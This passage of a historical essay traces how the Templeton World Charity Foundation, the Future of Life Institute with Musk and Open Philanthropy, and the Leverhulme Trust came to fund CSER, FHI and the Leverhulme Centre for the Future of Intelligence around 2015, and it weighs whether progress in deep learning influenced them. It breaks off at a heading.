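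CSER's seminar series opened in March 2015 with a debate on experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch multiplied the small chance of an escape by the number of people a pandemic might kill, and concluded that a year of this work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist who had co-written one of the original studies, replied that the experiments could show whether governments should spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic. CSER would have seemed to a funder in early 2015 to be at least as busy with viruses as with computers.

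By then the money was finally arriving. Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong in March that CSER had enjoyed "considerable recent success in grantwriting and fundraising".

### The Templeton grant

The largest award came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, founded by the investor John Templeton. It gave $2,744,668 for "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project that ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018 with Price as director. Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV lists a project of almost the same name at £1.8 million, roughly the same sum at the 2015 exchange rate. That is £600,000 a year, nearly as much as FHI's entire budget in April 2014.

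*Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's official page for the grant, contains several paragraphs of reasons, almost certainly the applicants' rather than the foundation's. The writers say "we will refine the model" and hope that "these efforts" will reduce the chance of extinction, so they must be the people doing the research. Below the text is a disclaimer that opinions on the page do not necessarily reflect the foundation's views.

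Without that abstract, little information about the grant remains. The foundation supplied the title, dates and amount, and filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes", a vague category that shows little except that no funding programme obviously suited CSER. The foundation later wrote about the centre on a newer version of the Templeton World Charity Foundation page. In a one-line video description, it wrote that CSER's scientists explore "biological, environmental, and AI risks", and in the accompanying text it argued that "big questions demand collaboration and parallel research". The description lists AI as one risk among others, but both texts came after the award, so they can't show much about why the foundation made it.

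The applicants' abstract is better evidence of what they thought would persuade a funder. They began with asteroids and nuclear war, then wrote that many distinguished scientists were worried about new technologies, "e.g., artificial intelligence or biotechnology". They said such technologies might give a few people the power to cause a catastrophe, and that AI might leave that power with no human at all. They gave AI slightly more attention than biotechnology because they thought it posed this additional danger. They did not mention any recent advance in AI. Their main argument was that extreme technological risks had received "little serious scientific attention", which would have been just as true in 2005.

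The project aimed to develop a general method. CSER would start with a preliminary model of what it takes to study and manage such risks, put parts of it into practice, and revise it according to what worked. On its project page, CSER hypothesised that one interdisciplinary centre with strong links to technologists and policymakers would produce insights that scattered researchers would miss. This hypothesis could be tested as well on engineered viruses as on AI.

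Progress in deep learning may explain why this proposal succeeded when the European one had failed. Price told Hebden in April 2015 that AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". He had an interest in claiming some credit, and the progress of AI itself probably did more. Hebden noted that the founders of DeepMind had recently been among those voicing concern. A foundation considering CSER's proposal in 2014 or 2015 might therefore have found the subject less eccentric.

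But CSER had also begun approaching a different kind of funder. After the European decision, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several foundations might be more open to this sort of research, and that CSER would apply to them early in 2014. A private foundation can back an unusual subject without asking whether it counts as a discipline. By then the applicants also had a year's practice and two sets of encouraging rankings. These explanations are at least as plausible, and they fit better with an abstract with nothing about progress in machine learning.

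### The first researchers

CSER began recruiting before the Templeton project started. On 22 March 2015, it advertised up to four postdoctoral posts on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk" (CSER, 2015). CSER suggested research on how to evaluate extreme risks ethically, how to spot new ones early, and how to encourage responsible innovation. None of these subjects was specific to AI, and applicants could also propose their own.

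The three senior academics in the advertisement were an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer, and one LessWrong reader couldn't see what they had in common or who was supposed to apply. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)* that some of the money was tied to particular projects but some was relatively unconstrained, so the centre could look for ideas it had missed. He expected AI to be "a continuing focus", and suggested that a computer scientist might divide their time between CSER and a technical group.

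CSER hired three people. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, came from Google in September 2015. Yang Liu, a logician and decision theorist from Columbia University, followed in October to work on problems in decision theory that bear on advanced AI. Bonnie Wintle was due to join in February 2016 to lead the work on spotting new risks. CSER had some freedom in choosing these appointments, and one of the three, Liu's, was mainly about AI. It concerned theoretical future systems. Liu studied how an ideal agent should make decisions, which doesn't depend on whether engineers build that agent from neural networks.

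The Templeton money paid for four more posts, which CSER advertised in October. *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) describes three research jobs and one for a project manager. The first researcher would study cost-benefit analysis, future generations and how to weigh tiny chances of enormous losses. The second would ask whether scientists' habits make them bad at managing extreme risks. The third would study how to make inventors more careful without discouraging invention. The advertisement mentions AI once, alongside biotechnology and geoengineering, as an example of a relevant technical field.

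Ó hÉigeartaigh was aiming for nine or ten postdocs by the end of 2016. That August he counted eight researchers, up from one the previous September, with a couple more on the way (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2016, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*). He attributed the large share of philosophy and social science in the first grants partly to CSER's "initial reputational resources, leadership, and opportunities", which included having a philosopher as academic director. He expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

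### How much of the money was for AI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV, which dates from about the middle of 2015, lists four grants.

| Grant | Amount | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing Extreme Technological Risks (Templeton) | £1.8m | No |
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | £0.8m | No |
| Extreme Technological Risk and the Global Environment | £0.3m | No |
| Joint AI policy centre with Oxford | £1.0m | Yes |
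| Total | £3.9m | |

The total is about thirty times Tallinn's initial outlay, so his seed money did what he intended. It overstates what Cambridge received, however, because the £1 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded in July 2015 was shared with FHI. If *s* is Cambridge's part of that grant, in millions of pounds, the proportion of CSER's money specific to AI is

$$\frac{s}{2.9 + s}$$

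Counting the whole £1 million gives 26 per cent, the highest possible figure. An equal split would give 15 per cent of a £3.4 million total. At least 74 per cent of the money was therefore for projects that covered technological risk in general or the environment.

The CV also lists more than £6 million raised since January 2013. This total covers all the fundraising Ó hÉigeartaigh had led, in a period when he was also raising money for FHI, so it shouldn't be taken as CSER's income.

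Less is known about who paid for the two smaller Cambridge projects. The CV attributes the £0.8 million to combined sources. In *Fundraising Success*, CSER thanks the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Blavatnik Family Foundation, among others, for supporting its first phase of research, and some of them may have contributed. The Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment is on the same list and would be an obvious backer for the environmental project. The list doesn't include the funders' reasons, so any of them could have been motivated by AI, although Grantham's name makes that unlikely in its case.

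A grant's title is also an imperfect guide to how a centre spends the money. Liu's post came out of the general recruitment round, and the Templeton researchers were free to use AI as an example, so AI may have made up a larger share of CSER's research than of its grants. The figures also exclude the largest AI proposal from CSER in these years, the bid to the Leverhulme Trust that became CFI.

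## Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy and the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre of 2015

The £1 million for AI policy listed in Ó hÉigeartaigh's CV came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American charity. Both donors gave specifically for research on AI, which earlier funders of the two UK centres had rarely done. It is unclear whether Musk and Open Philanthropy were reacting to recent progress in machine learning or to arguments they could have heard ten years earlier.

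### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI started in Boston in 2014, with Jaan Tallinn among its founders and the physicist Max Tegmark as president. Volunteers did nearly all its work. FLI held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. In its annual report, *Making a Difference*, FLI counts 79 participants and thanks Tallinn for paying for the whole event. It spent $2.9 million that year, of which 5 per cent, or about $145,000, went on conferences, mostly the one in Puerto Rico.

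FHI took part in the conference, and CSER (2015) wrote that it had helped organise it. Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, attended and was already an adviser to CSER.

The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and the heads of AI research at several large companies signed the letter. On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million. Tallinn had spent less on the conference than on starting CSER. The conference led to a gift about seventy times its cost, though Musk might have funded such research without it.

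### How FLI chose the winners

The call for proposals at the end of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* offered about $6 million of Musk's money. Small groups could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years. Larger grants, of $500,000 to $2 million, would establish research centres, which had to work on AI policy. A centre would study which policies were possible, how to judge them and which were best, and would forecast how AI would develop under each. Unlike a funder working in responsive mode, FLI had chosen the subject, and FHI and CSER designed a centre to fit it.

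Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March 2015, and those FLI invited to submit full proposals did so by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals before a panel met in late June. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants, who had asked for $105 million in total. A fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the grants on FLI's advice. Universities could charge no more than 15 per cent for overheads (buildings and administration).

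The field was so small that the people running the competition knew many of the applicants. Daniel Dewey of FHI was "highly involved in administering" it, according to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a write-up of Open Philanthropy's contribution published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had helped create Open Philanthropy. The largest award went to Dewey's director, Nick Bostrom. Open Philanthropy's staff, who had read the proposals and attended the final panel meeting, thought the panel had consistently judged on quality.

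But they were not entirely independent judges of FHI. Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to contribute, was a friend of Dewey's and still a research associate at the institute. The version of the write-up on Open Philanthropy's website omits these disclosures. None of this shows that the panel favoured FHI. Very few groups could have made a serious bid for a centre on long-term AI policy, and most would have had friends among the organisers.

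### Reconciling the totals

FLI has published several figures for the programme. In its announcement of 1 July, reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI said it planned to award about $7 million. The annual report gives $7.1 million, and FLI's later page on the programme gives $6.5 million. One version of the announcement is titled *$11M AI safety research program launched* (Future of Life Institute). The 37 amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which matches none of these figures exactly.

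The figures probably measure different things. Musk had promised $10 million and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, for a total of about $11 million across the whole programme. Only $6 million of Musk's money was available for the first round, so with Open Philanthropy's contribution FLI had $7,186,000 to spend, close to the $7.1 million in the annual report. The $6.7 million is what the panel recommended. The $6.5 million may be what FLI eventually paid, since it released many grants in yearly instalments and kept funding only the successful projects.

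That leaves a gap of about $480,000 between the money available and the grants recommended. A condition on Musk's gift may explain part of it. He required FLI to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made short projects awkward to fund. If $300,000 of the first year's money went to one-year projects, and every other project cost the same each year, FLI would have $300,000 left over in the second year and again in the third. Open Philanthropy's money helped FLI get around this problem. Open Philanthropy also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

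### The Strategic AI Research Centre

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant was the only one for a centre and made up 22 per cent of the recommended total. At the exchange rate of the time, about $1.56 to the pound, it was worth £960,000, which the universities rounded to £1 million. Open Philanthropy's whole contribution was $314,000 less than this grant, so at least that much of the centre's money must have come from Musk.

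*Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the applicants' summary from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and industry. The centre would focus on what happens as AI systems "come to exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest". The applicants feared irresponsible governments as well as the technology itself. They argued that policy on powerful technologies such as nuclear fission had often come after the technology was in use, creating catastrophic risks. They thought safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to begin before anyone could build it.

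This argument depends on how long good policy takes compared with how much warning there will be. It does not require a forecast that superintelligence is close, and the summary mentions no recent advance in machine learning. But researchers who start decades early must write policy for machines whose design they don't know. Open Philanthropy had a similar doubt about the whole field, and thought it was too early to be confident about which lines of research would matter.

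CSER named Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh as the joint centre's leaders in the same notice in which Price described CFI's aims. At FHI's full cost of £77,000 a year for a researcher, the grant would have paid for only about four people for three years, split between two universities.

The first results, in 2016, included a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should share their work openly and a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*). Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at DeepMind, studied how people could interrupt a program that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid interruption. Their work was relevant to current systems such as DeepMind's Atari player, which learned from rewards, although the centre's application had mentioned no current systems. The centre also held two workshops, one on controlling AI and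 one on policy. At the policy workshop, participants and Open Philanthropy brainstormed ideas for large funders interested in existential risk.

Nearly all the continuing projects in Kumar's list belonged to people at Oxford. According to the Cambridge entry, Cambridge was working to set up CFI, which would "greatly leverage" the joint centre's work over the next decade. The grantees thus regarded the Leverhulme centre partly as a continuation of what Musk and Open Philanthropy had funded.

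### What FHI gained

FHI's researchers also won two smaller grants, according to Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Owain Evans planned to develop ways for a computer to infer what people value from their choices, allowing for procrastination and mistakes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose grant FLI listed under the Centre for Effective Altruism, would model which kinds of AI safety research to fund first, given uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive and how it will work.

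| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Strategic AI Research Centre (Bostrom) | $1,500,000 |
| Inferring human values (Evans) | $227,212 |
| Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety (Cotton-Barratt) | $119,670 |
| Total | $1,846,882 |

The total matches the $1.8 million that Sandberg gives for FHI's researchers, but he can only have reached that figure by counting all of the joint centre's money, including Cambridge's part. If the two universities divided the centre's money equally, FHI's share of the total was about $1.1 million.

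The full sum was worth about £1.18 million, or 27 per cent of the £4.385 million in FHI's accounts for roughly the previous ten years. If the centre's money was split equally, the figure is 16 per cent. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because those accounts leave out academic grants. Even so, FHI gained at least as much in one day as it used to raise in a year, and all of it was for AI.

Three other grants went to Oxford and Cambridge researchers outside FHI and CSER. Michael Wooldridge at Oxford received $125,000 to begin a code of ethics for AI research. At Cambridge, Adrian Weller received $50,000 to study AI programs that police other AI programs, and Ramana Kumar received $36,750 for work on how a program could trust a modified version of itself. Altogether, projects at the two universities accounted for about $2.06 million, or 31 per cent of the recommended total.

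### Why Musk gave

In a short statement on the day of his gift, Musk said that many "leading AI researchers" were calling AI safety important, and that he agreed and was therefore committing the money to research on keeping AI beneficial (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He also joked on Twitter, "It's all fun and games until someone loses an I" (Space Daily, 2015, *Elon Musk Donates 10 Mln to Keep Artificial Intelligence Human Friendly*). He didn't mention any advance in machine learning in either statement.

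FLI later wrote that the researchers' widespread agreement had moved Musk to give. He was already alarmed about AI by then. The previous October he had compared it to "summoning the demon" and suggested that it might be humanity's biggest threat, according to socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). The letter probably persuaded him that respectable scientists were willing to do the research and that FLI could find them.

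The letter was more specific than Musk was. Its examples of AI's recent successes included speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, driverless cars, walking robots and programs that answer questions. Deep learning had produced much of the progress in the first three. If the letter affected Musk's decision, deep learning did too, at least indirectly.

He also knew about deep learning more directly, having invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In an email that the website Edge briefly published in November 2014, he wrote that AI was advancing extremely fast, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast. He thought something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. He wrote this two months before his gift, so he was not explaining it, and he named a company rather than a particular result. The email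 is still the best evidence that deep learning influenced any early donor to the UK centres, and the official statement of 15 January does not include this evidence.

### FLI's and Open Philanthropy's reasons

FLI's own texts refer to progress in AI without saying what it was. The call for proposals argues that the "significant success" of AI research made safety research timely. The January press release says only that AI research was "progressing steadily". The July announcement opens with "rapid industry investment in developing smarter artificial intelligence". Much of that investment was in deep learning, as Google's purchase of DeepMind shows, but the announcement doesn't describe what the companies' programs could do. It also quotes Tallinn comparing advanced AI to a rocket that needs steering once it picks up speed.

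Open Philanthropy explained its reasons much more fully. It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 because it thought it plausible that machines would match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks "sometime this century". It saw FLI's competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and wanted the competition to go well so that good researchers would not give up on the subject. Its programme officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first proposals with help from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy then concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. It added $1,186,000, which was enough to fund all the proposals the panel thought strongest.

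None of these reasons relies on a recent advance. Open Philanthropy's write-up mentions deep learning only in a complaint that it and other "cutting-edge topics" were somewhat under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that the competition was partly to blame. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application less worthwhile, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. FLI's list of projects supports the complaint, since only two of the 37 were mainly about deep learning, and they received 2 per cent of the money. Fuxin Li, at Georgia Tech, received $121,642 to predict when a deep network would be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000 to study whether such networks could learn moral concepts.

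Open Philanthropy therefore knew about deep learning, thought it important and wanted more research on it. That makes deep learning's absence from several pages of reasons more significant than its absence from Musk's statement. But the page refers readers to a separate write-up for the fuller case on AI risk, and deep learning may have done more to convince Open Philanthropy that the cause was urgent than that this competition needed money.

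### Bostrom's book in the Oxford announcement

Oxford offered another explanation for the money in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). It said the grant would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI, and that this growth "follows" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed. CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) announced the same award without mentioning the book.

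Oxford's release is reliable on the size of the grant and the names of the partners, because the funder would notice a mistake. It is much less reliable on the reasons for the gift, since Oxford had an obvious interest in crediting its own professor, and the word "follows" indicates only the order of events. Bostrom gave a different account in the same release, saying that there had been much talk about the future of AI and that Musk had "decided to actually do something about it".

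The application is better evidence of the book's influence. Its summary uses Bostrom's word "superintelligence" and, like the book, discusses preparing for such machines before they exist. This suited FLI's call, which gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". The book probably helped FHI by giving it a developed argument on the subject FLI wanted to fund. Musk's endorsement suggests that the book may have influenced him too, but by then he had also seen DeepMind's progress from the inside, and his statements about the gift don't distinguish between the two influences.

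## The Leverhulme Trust's competition for research centres, 2014–2015

FLI had chosen AI before anyone applied, whereas the Leverhulme Trust let universities propose almost any subject. The Trust offered about ten times what the joint Oxford–Cambridge centre had won, and one of its first four awards went to a centre on AI. Its reasons for that award therefore depend on how it compared AI with very different subjects, and it published little about that comparison.

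### A fortune from soap

William Lever, the first Viscount Leverhulme, made his money from soap. When he died in 1925, he left some of his shares in Lever Brothers to support certain trade charities and fund scholarships for research and education. The shares later became a holding in Unilever. According to the Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2020* (2020), a separate charity has supported the trade causes since 1983, and the Trust spends its money only on research and education.

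All the Leverhulme Trust's income between 2010 and 2014 came from investments. It rose from £59.1 million to £78.8 million a year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE LEVERHULME TRUST*. Trustees with investment income don't have to please donors or ministers, so they can back a subject that sounds eccentric.

Gordon Marshall, a sociologist, became the Trust's director in 2011 (Leverhulme Trust, 2015). He had previously run the Economic and Social Research Council, the main public funder of British social science, and then the University of Reading. In a talk at the University of Kent in October 2013, he called the Trust a "small peer review shop off Fleet Street", according to notes by a research officer there (Fundermental, *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013*, 2013). The Trust had 14 staff and received about 4,000 applications a year.

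He told the audience that the Trust wanted work that would produce a step change in understanding and had no interest in claims about impact, the practical benefits that public funders increasingly asked researchers to promise. He also told them not to look for a hidden agenda, because the Trust just wanted to fund the best research. Funders often say this, but he said it fourteen months before the centres competition began, when he had no award to defend. In the Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2023* (2023), the retiring chairman described the same policy as a belief that academics are the best judges of where the interesting questions lie.

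Marshall listed the kinds of work the Trust ruled out: clinical medicine, policy-driven research, advocacy, and work with immediate commercial uses. This was awkward for people worried about AI, because FLI's grants for centres were only for policy research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was helping to lead the centre that won one of those grants while also developing the Cambridge proposal for Leverhulme. FLI wanted a plan for AI policy and Leverhulme wanted fundamental research, so a difference between the two applications could reflect the funders' rules as much as any change in what the applicants believed.

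### A competition without a subject

The Trust announced the new scheme on 10 December 2014. Each centre could receive up to £10 million over ten years. By comparison, the Trust's ordinary project grants in 2020 were worth up to £500,000 over five years.

Before this competition, the trustees chose the themes for the Trust's largest grants, called Programme Grants, which were worth up to £1.75 million each. These were the exception in 2013, when 96 per cent of the Trust's awards were in responsive mode. The themes for the 2012 competition were conspiracies, patronage and value, according to Bournemouth University (2011). Reviewers were to score proposals partly on how far they departed from an established specialism and on the topic's importance "as a future issue of debate".

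The trustees could therefore have commissioned research on AI by making it a theme, as they had done with conspiracies. Instead they offered nearly six times as much money per award and let applicants choose the subject. This is better evidence that the Trust did not set out to fund AI than Marshall's general assurances are.

### What the criteria rewarded

In its January 2015 newsletter, the Leverhulme Trust asked for "disruptive" thinking. Fundermental reported that when the Kent research officer telephoned to ask what this meant, the Trust's staff were surprised by the question and said they just meant something "out of the ordinary" that would change how people think and work. On that reading, a new approach to medieval history could be disruptive. However, an applicant might have taken the word as a hint to propose something about technology, because in the technology industry it usually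 describes a product that upsets an established business.

Universities had to promise a step-change (a large, sudden improvement) in their chosen field, but the guidelines also allowed them to establish a new one. This suited research on the long-term effects of AI, as it would have ten years earlier, because there were plenty of open questions but very few university posts.

The Trust also hoped that centres might use several disciplines to study "an emerging topic of societal significance". This is the criterion most likely to have made deep learning a factor in the decision. A topic is emerging only if something about it has changed, and the most obvious change in AI was its recent progress in recognising images and playing video games. But applicants could also point to growing public concern about AI, or to the small number of scholars who had begun to study its effects. The Trust qualified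 this hope with "perhaps", so a bid on an old topic could also win.

Duplication was a more serious problem for the Cambridge applicants. The Kent officer understood the guidelines to mean that no equivalent centre could exist anywhere in the world. The Trust's rule for the second round was milder, excluding centres that would "duplicate existing activity at a comparable scale", according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*. Either version would have made it risky to propose a centre on existential risk from AI, because CSER already existed at Cambridge and FHI called itself the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. A centre on the long-term impacts of AI in general, with FHI as a partner, was much easier to defend as new. The rule may help explain why CFI's subject was broader than the dangers that had first brought Huw Price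 and Jaan Tallinn together.

### Ten ideas at Kent

Each British university could lead only one bid, so the Trust had far fewer bids to read and the universities did much of the selection themselves.

Kent gave its academics about six weeks to submit a three-page outline. The research officer met at least three groups planning to apply and answered many questions, including whether a film-maker counted as a staff cost. Ten groups submitted proposals, and a panel drawn from across the faculties chose one. The officer compared the choice to judging apples against pears with only Leverhulme's "gnomic pronouncements" as guidance. The officer resented having to "do the funder's work for them", but thought the competition had started ten collaborations that might prove useful.

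This is a humorous column about a single university, and others may have run their contests differently. But every university with more than one good idea had to make some choice of this kind. If a university had *m* proposals and *N* universities submitted bids, an average proposal's chance of winning one of the four awards was

$$\frac{1}{m} \times \frac{4}{N}$$

With Kent's ten proposals, the chance would be 1 in 125 if there were, say, 50 bids nationally, and 1 in 250 if there were 100.

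Cambridge therefore had to choose the AI proposal before the Trust could. Cambridge is a much larger university than Kent and may have had more than ten ideas to choose from. The Trust's stated reasons can explain only its own choice, so they would not show whether deep learning influenced Cambridge's.

The limit applied only to the university leading a bid, so a university could improve its chances by joining bids led by others. Imperial College London was a partner in both CFI and the winning centre led by Liverpool.

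### Who decided, and when

In its newsletter, the Trust referred applicants to its website for the deadlines. Kent was still preparing to develop its chosen proposal when the officer's column first appeared in March 2015, so universities probably submitted their bids that spring or later. The first round probably began with outline bids, followed by full applications from the strongest candidates, as the second did. The Trust Board made the awards at its last meeting of 2015, and the Trust announced them on 3 December.

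The University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee* reproduces much of that announcement. The Trust said the exceptionally high quality of the bids had made selection difficult. It did not publish the number of bids or name the judges.

Under the Trust's usual procedure, as Marshall explained at Kent, the trustees had the final say but relied on outside reviewers and a small group of academic advisers. The trustees came mainly from business. Of the 14 listed in the 2020 annual report, only the biologist Keith Gull has the title of professor, and the chairman, Niall FitzGerald, had once run Unilever. The board may have been somewhat different in 2015, but Marshall described trustees who respected academics and took their advice, which suggests that academics advised and trustees decided then too.

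These two groups had probably heard about AI in different ways. A computer scientist reviewing the Cambridge bid in 2015 would have known about the ImageNet results and might well have thought they made the proposal timely. A retired executive was more likely to have read newspaper articles in which famous people warned about intelligent machines. Either the results or the warnings could have helped the bid, but the Trust keeps its reviewers' comments confidential.

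In its second call, the Trust wrote that many first-round proposals had covered several disciplines but were "framed primarily in physical and life science terms". It hoped that the next round would include the humanities and social sciences "more authentically". Price was a philosopher, while the directors of the other three winning centres were an anatomist, a chemist and a scientist who studied plants and climate. The Cambridge bid would have stood out among these proposals regardless of what was happening in machine learning. However, the Trust may have noticed the imbalance only afterwards, so it isn't clear that standing out in this way helped Price.

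### The four winners

Each centre received a single sentence of description from the Leverhulme Trust in its January 2016 newsletter. The table paraphrases them.

| Subject | University and director | What the Trust expected |
|---|---|---|
| Future of intelligence | Cambridge, Huw Price | A new interdisciplinary field on AI's long-term impacts |
| Forensic science | Dundee, Sue Black | An end to inertia in forensic science, and a route to innovation |
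| Functional materials design | Liverpool, Andrew Cooper | A revolution in design at the atomic scale, using chemistry and computer science |
| Climate change mitigation | Sheffield, David Beerling | Work on one of humanity's greatest challenges this century |

The centres met the criteria in different ways. CFI aimed to create a new field. Dundee aimed to repair forensic science, which Black told her university was in "crisis", with gaps in the research behind evidence as familiar as fingerprints and DNA. Cooper wanted to change how chemists design materials in general, rather than find a particular material. Sheffield's subject was neither new nor neglected, and the Trust justified it by the size of the problem.

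The Trust made no such claim about AI. It wrote about AI's "impacts", which could be good or bad, and used the language of challenges facing humanity only for climate change. Nothing in these four sentences indicates that CFI had grown partly out of a centre for studying human extinction.

The sentence about Liverpool is the only one that refers to the current state of computing. The Trust wrote that Cooper's team would combine chemical knowledge with "state-of-the-art computer science". Liverpool planned to use advanced computing as a research tool, so a description of the project had to include it. CFI would study what AI might do to society, which the Trust could describe without discussing the technology.

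The wording of the sentences may not be the Trust's own, either. The Trust expected Dundee to create a pathway for "innovation, enterprise and enlightened engagement", and Niamh Nic Daeid, one of the Dundee team, used the same phrase in the university's announcement the month before. The Liverpool announcement, reproduced in Innovate UK Business Connect's *£10M Awarded for Leverhulme Centre in New Materials* (2015), also describes combining chemical knowledge with state-of-the-art computer science to design materials "at the atomic scale". Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* promised interdisciplinary research into "the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence", the Trust's exact phrase.

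The universities could have copied an earlier text by the Trust, but a funder is unlikely to have invented a phrase as specific as Dundee's. The Trust and each university probably both drew on that university's application. In that case, the Trust's sentence about CFI gives a reason that Cambridge first put into words and the Trust was willing to publish under its own name. The sentence shows that the Trust accepted the case for a new field, but not whether the judges found that case convincing because of the quality of the proposal, the need for the research or recent events in AI.

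### Marshall's vote of confidence

Marshall gave a longer statement when the Trust announced the awards. He called the centres a major investment in "discovery-led research" and a vote of confidence in Britain's researchers. He said the investment came while money for scholarship was "under great pressure". The Dundee and Trinity notices contain identical versions of the statement, so he had evidently written it for all four winners, and a reason specific to AI would not have suited it.

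The pressure he mentioned was real. The government had held its main science budget flat in cash terms since 2010, so inflation was eroding it. In 2014 the national assessment of university research also began to count impact, rewarding departments that could show practical benefits. Marshall had told the Kent audience that he didn't care about impact, and "discovery-led" was a polite way of saying so. His statement suggests that the scheme was mainly meant to protect this kind of research, and that the academics doing it would choose the subjects.

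### A tenth of the year's awards

In his newsletter column on the awards, "Noughty – but nice", Marshall reported that the board had awarded £70 million at its final meeting, taking the total for 2015 to £110 million. The Trust would pay for the centres over ten years, but he did not explain how they counted towards these figures.

The Trust probably counted the centres' grants in full. The four centres could cost a total of £40 million. At the same meeting, the Trust gave £10 million to arts organisations and £3 million in prizes, leaving £17 million for 33 major fellowships, the project grants and some smaller schemes. If it had counted only the centres' first year, at about £4 million, it would have had £53 million left for those other awards, more than the £44 million it spent on research projects in all of 2020.

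On that basis the centres made up 36 per cent of the year's awards, and CFI made up 9 per cent. The year's awards were unusually large for the Trust, totalling about 40 per cent more than its entire income in 2014. But CFI would cost at most £1 million a year over ten years, or 1.3 per cent of that income. The Trust could afford this even if it was wrong about AI, so the award is easier to explain without assuming that the trustees thought superintelligence was close.

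For the recipients, £10 million was a large sum. FHI's accounts for roughly its first decade added up to less than half of that. At FHI's full cost of £77,000 a year per researcher, £1 million a year would pay for about 13 researchers, though CFI would divide them between several universities. The length of the grant may have mattered almost as much as its size, since in 2014 FHI had guaranteed funding for only two more years.

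The Trust offered all four centres the same maximum grant. It gave as much to improve the science of criminal evidence as to study the future of intelligence. The arts scholarships awarded at the same meeting, shared among 59 organisations, were together worth as much as one centre's grant. These amounts don't suggest that the Trust considered AI especially urgent.

### How important AI had to look

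Although the competition was open, its judges still had to decide that AI mattered and would be worth studying until at least 2025.

In its 2020 report, the Trust defined significance, one of its general criteria, as relevance outside a single field and the ability to excite people in other disciplines. A project that brought philosophers together with computer scientists and psychologists could meet that standard without claiming that AI was dangerous or advancing quickly. The centres call added societal significance, but the judges applied it to subjects of very different ages. AI didn't need a recent breakthrough to compete with climate change, which had worried people for decades, or with Dundee's proposal, which was based on the lack of good evidence for old forensic methods.

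The applicants now had a narrower subject than in their failed European bid of 2013, a funder that said it welcomed risk, and two more years of progress in AI to point to. The narrower subject and the different funder could explain the better result on their own. But a reviewer who doubted in 2013 that machines would ever do much more than play chess would have found it harder to maintain that view two years later, mainly because of deep learning.

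Famous people's warnings may have done as much to make AI look significant, especially to trustees with no background in computing. International Business Times opened its report on the award with the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates before mentioning the grant. The Trust's own account of the award doesn't mention any of the three. But the journalist expected readers in December 2015 to know about their fears already, and the trustees, who also read newspapers, may have known about them too.

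## What Cambridge proposed and how it used progress in machine learning

The proposal that won Cambridge its Leverhulme grant does not appear to be public. The best substitutes are the winners' announcements from December 2015 and their later recollections. In the main announcement, a press release, the University of Cambridge made several arguments for a centre on AI, most of which would have applied equally well before the deep-learning results of 2012. The exception was an argument by Zoubin Ghahramani, the centre's deputy director, based on what machines had recently learned to do. The Trust's reviewers may have read a fuller technical case than the one given to the press, so the release is not enough to establish how much of the bid relied on recent progress.

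### Who made the bid

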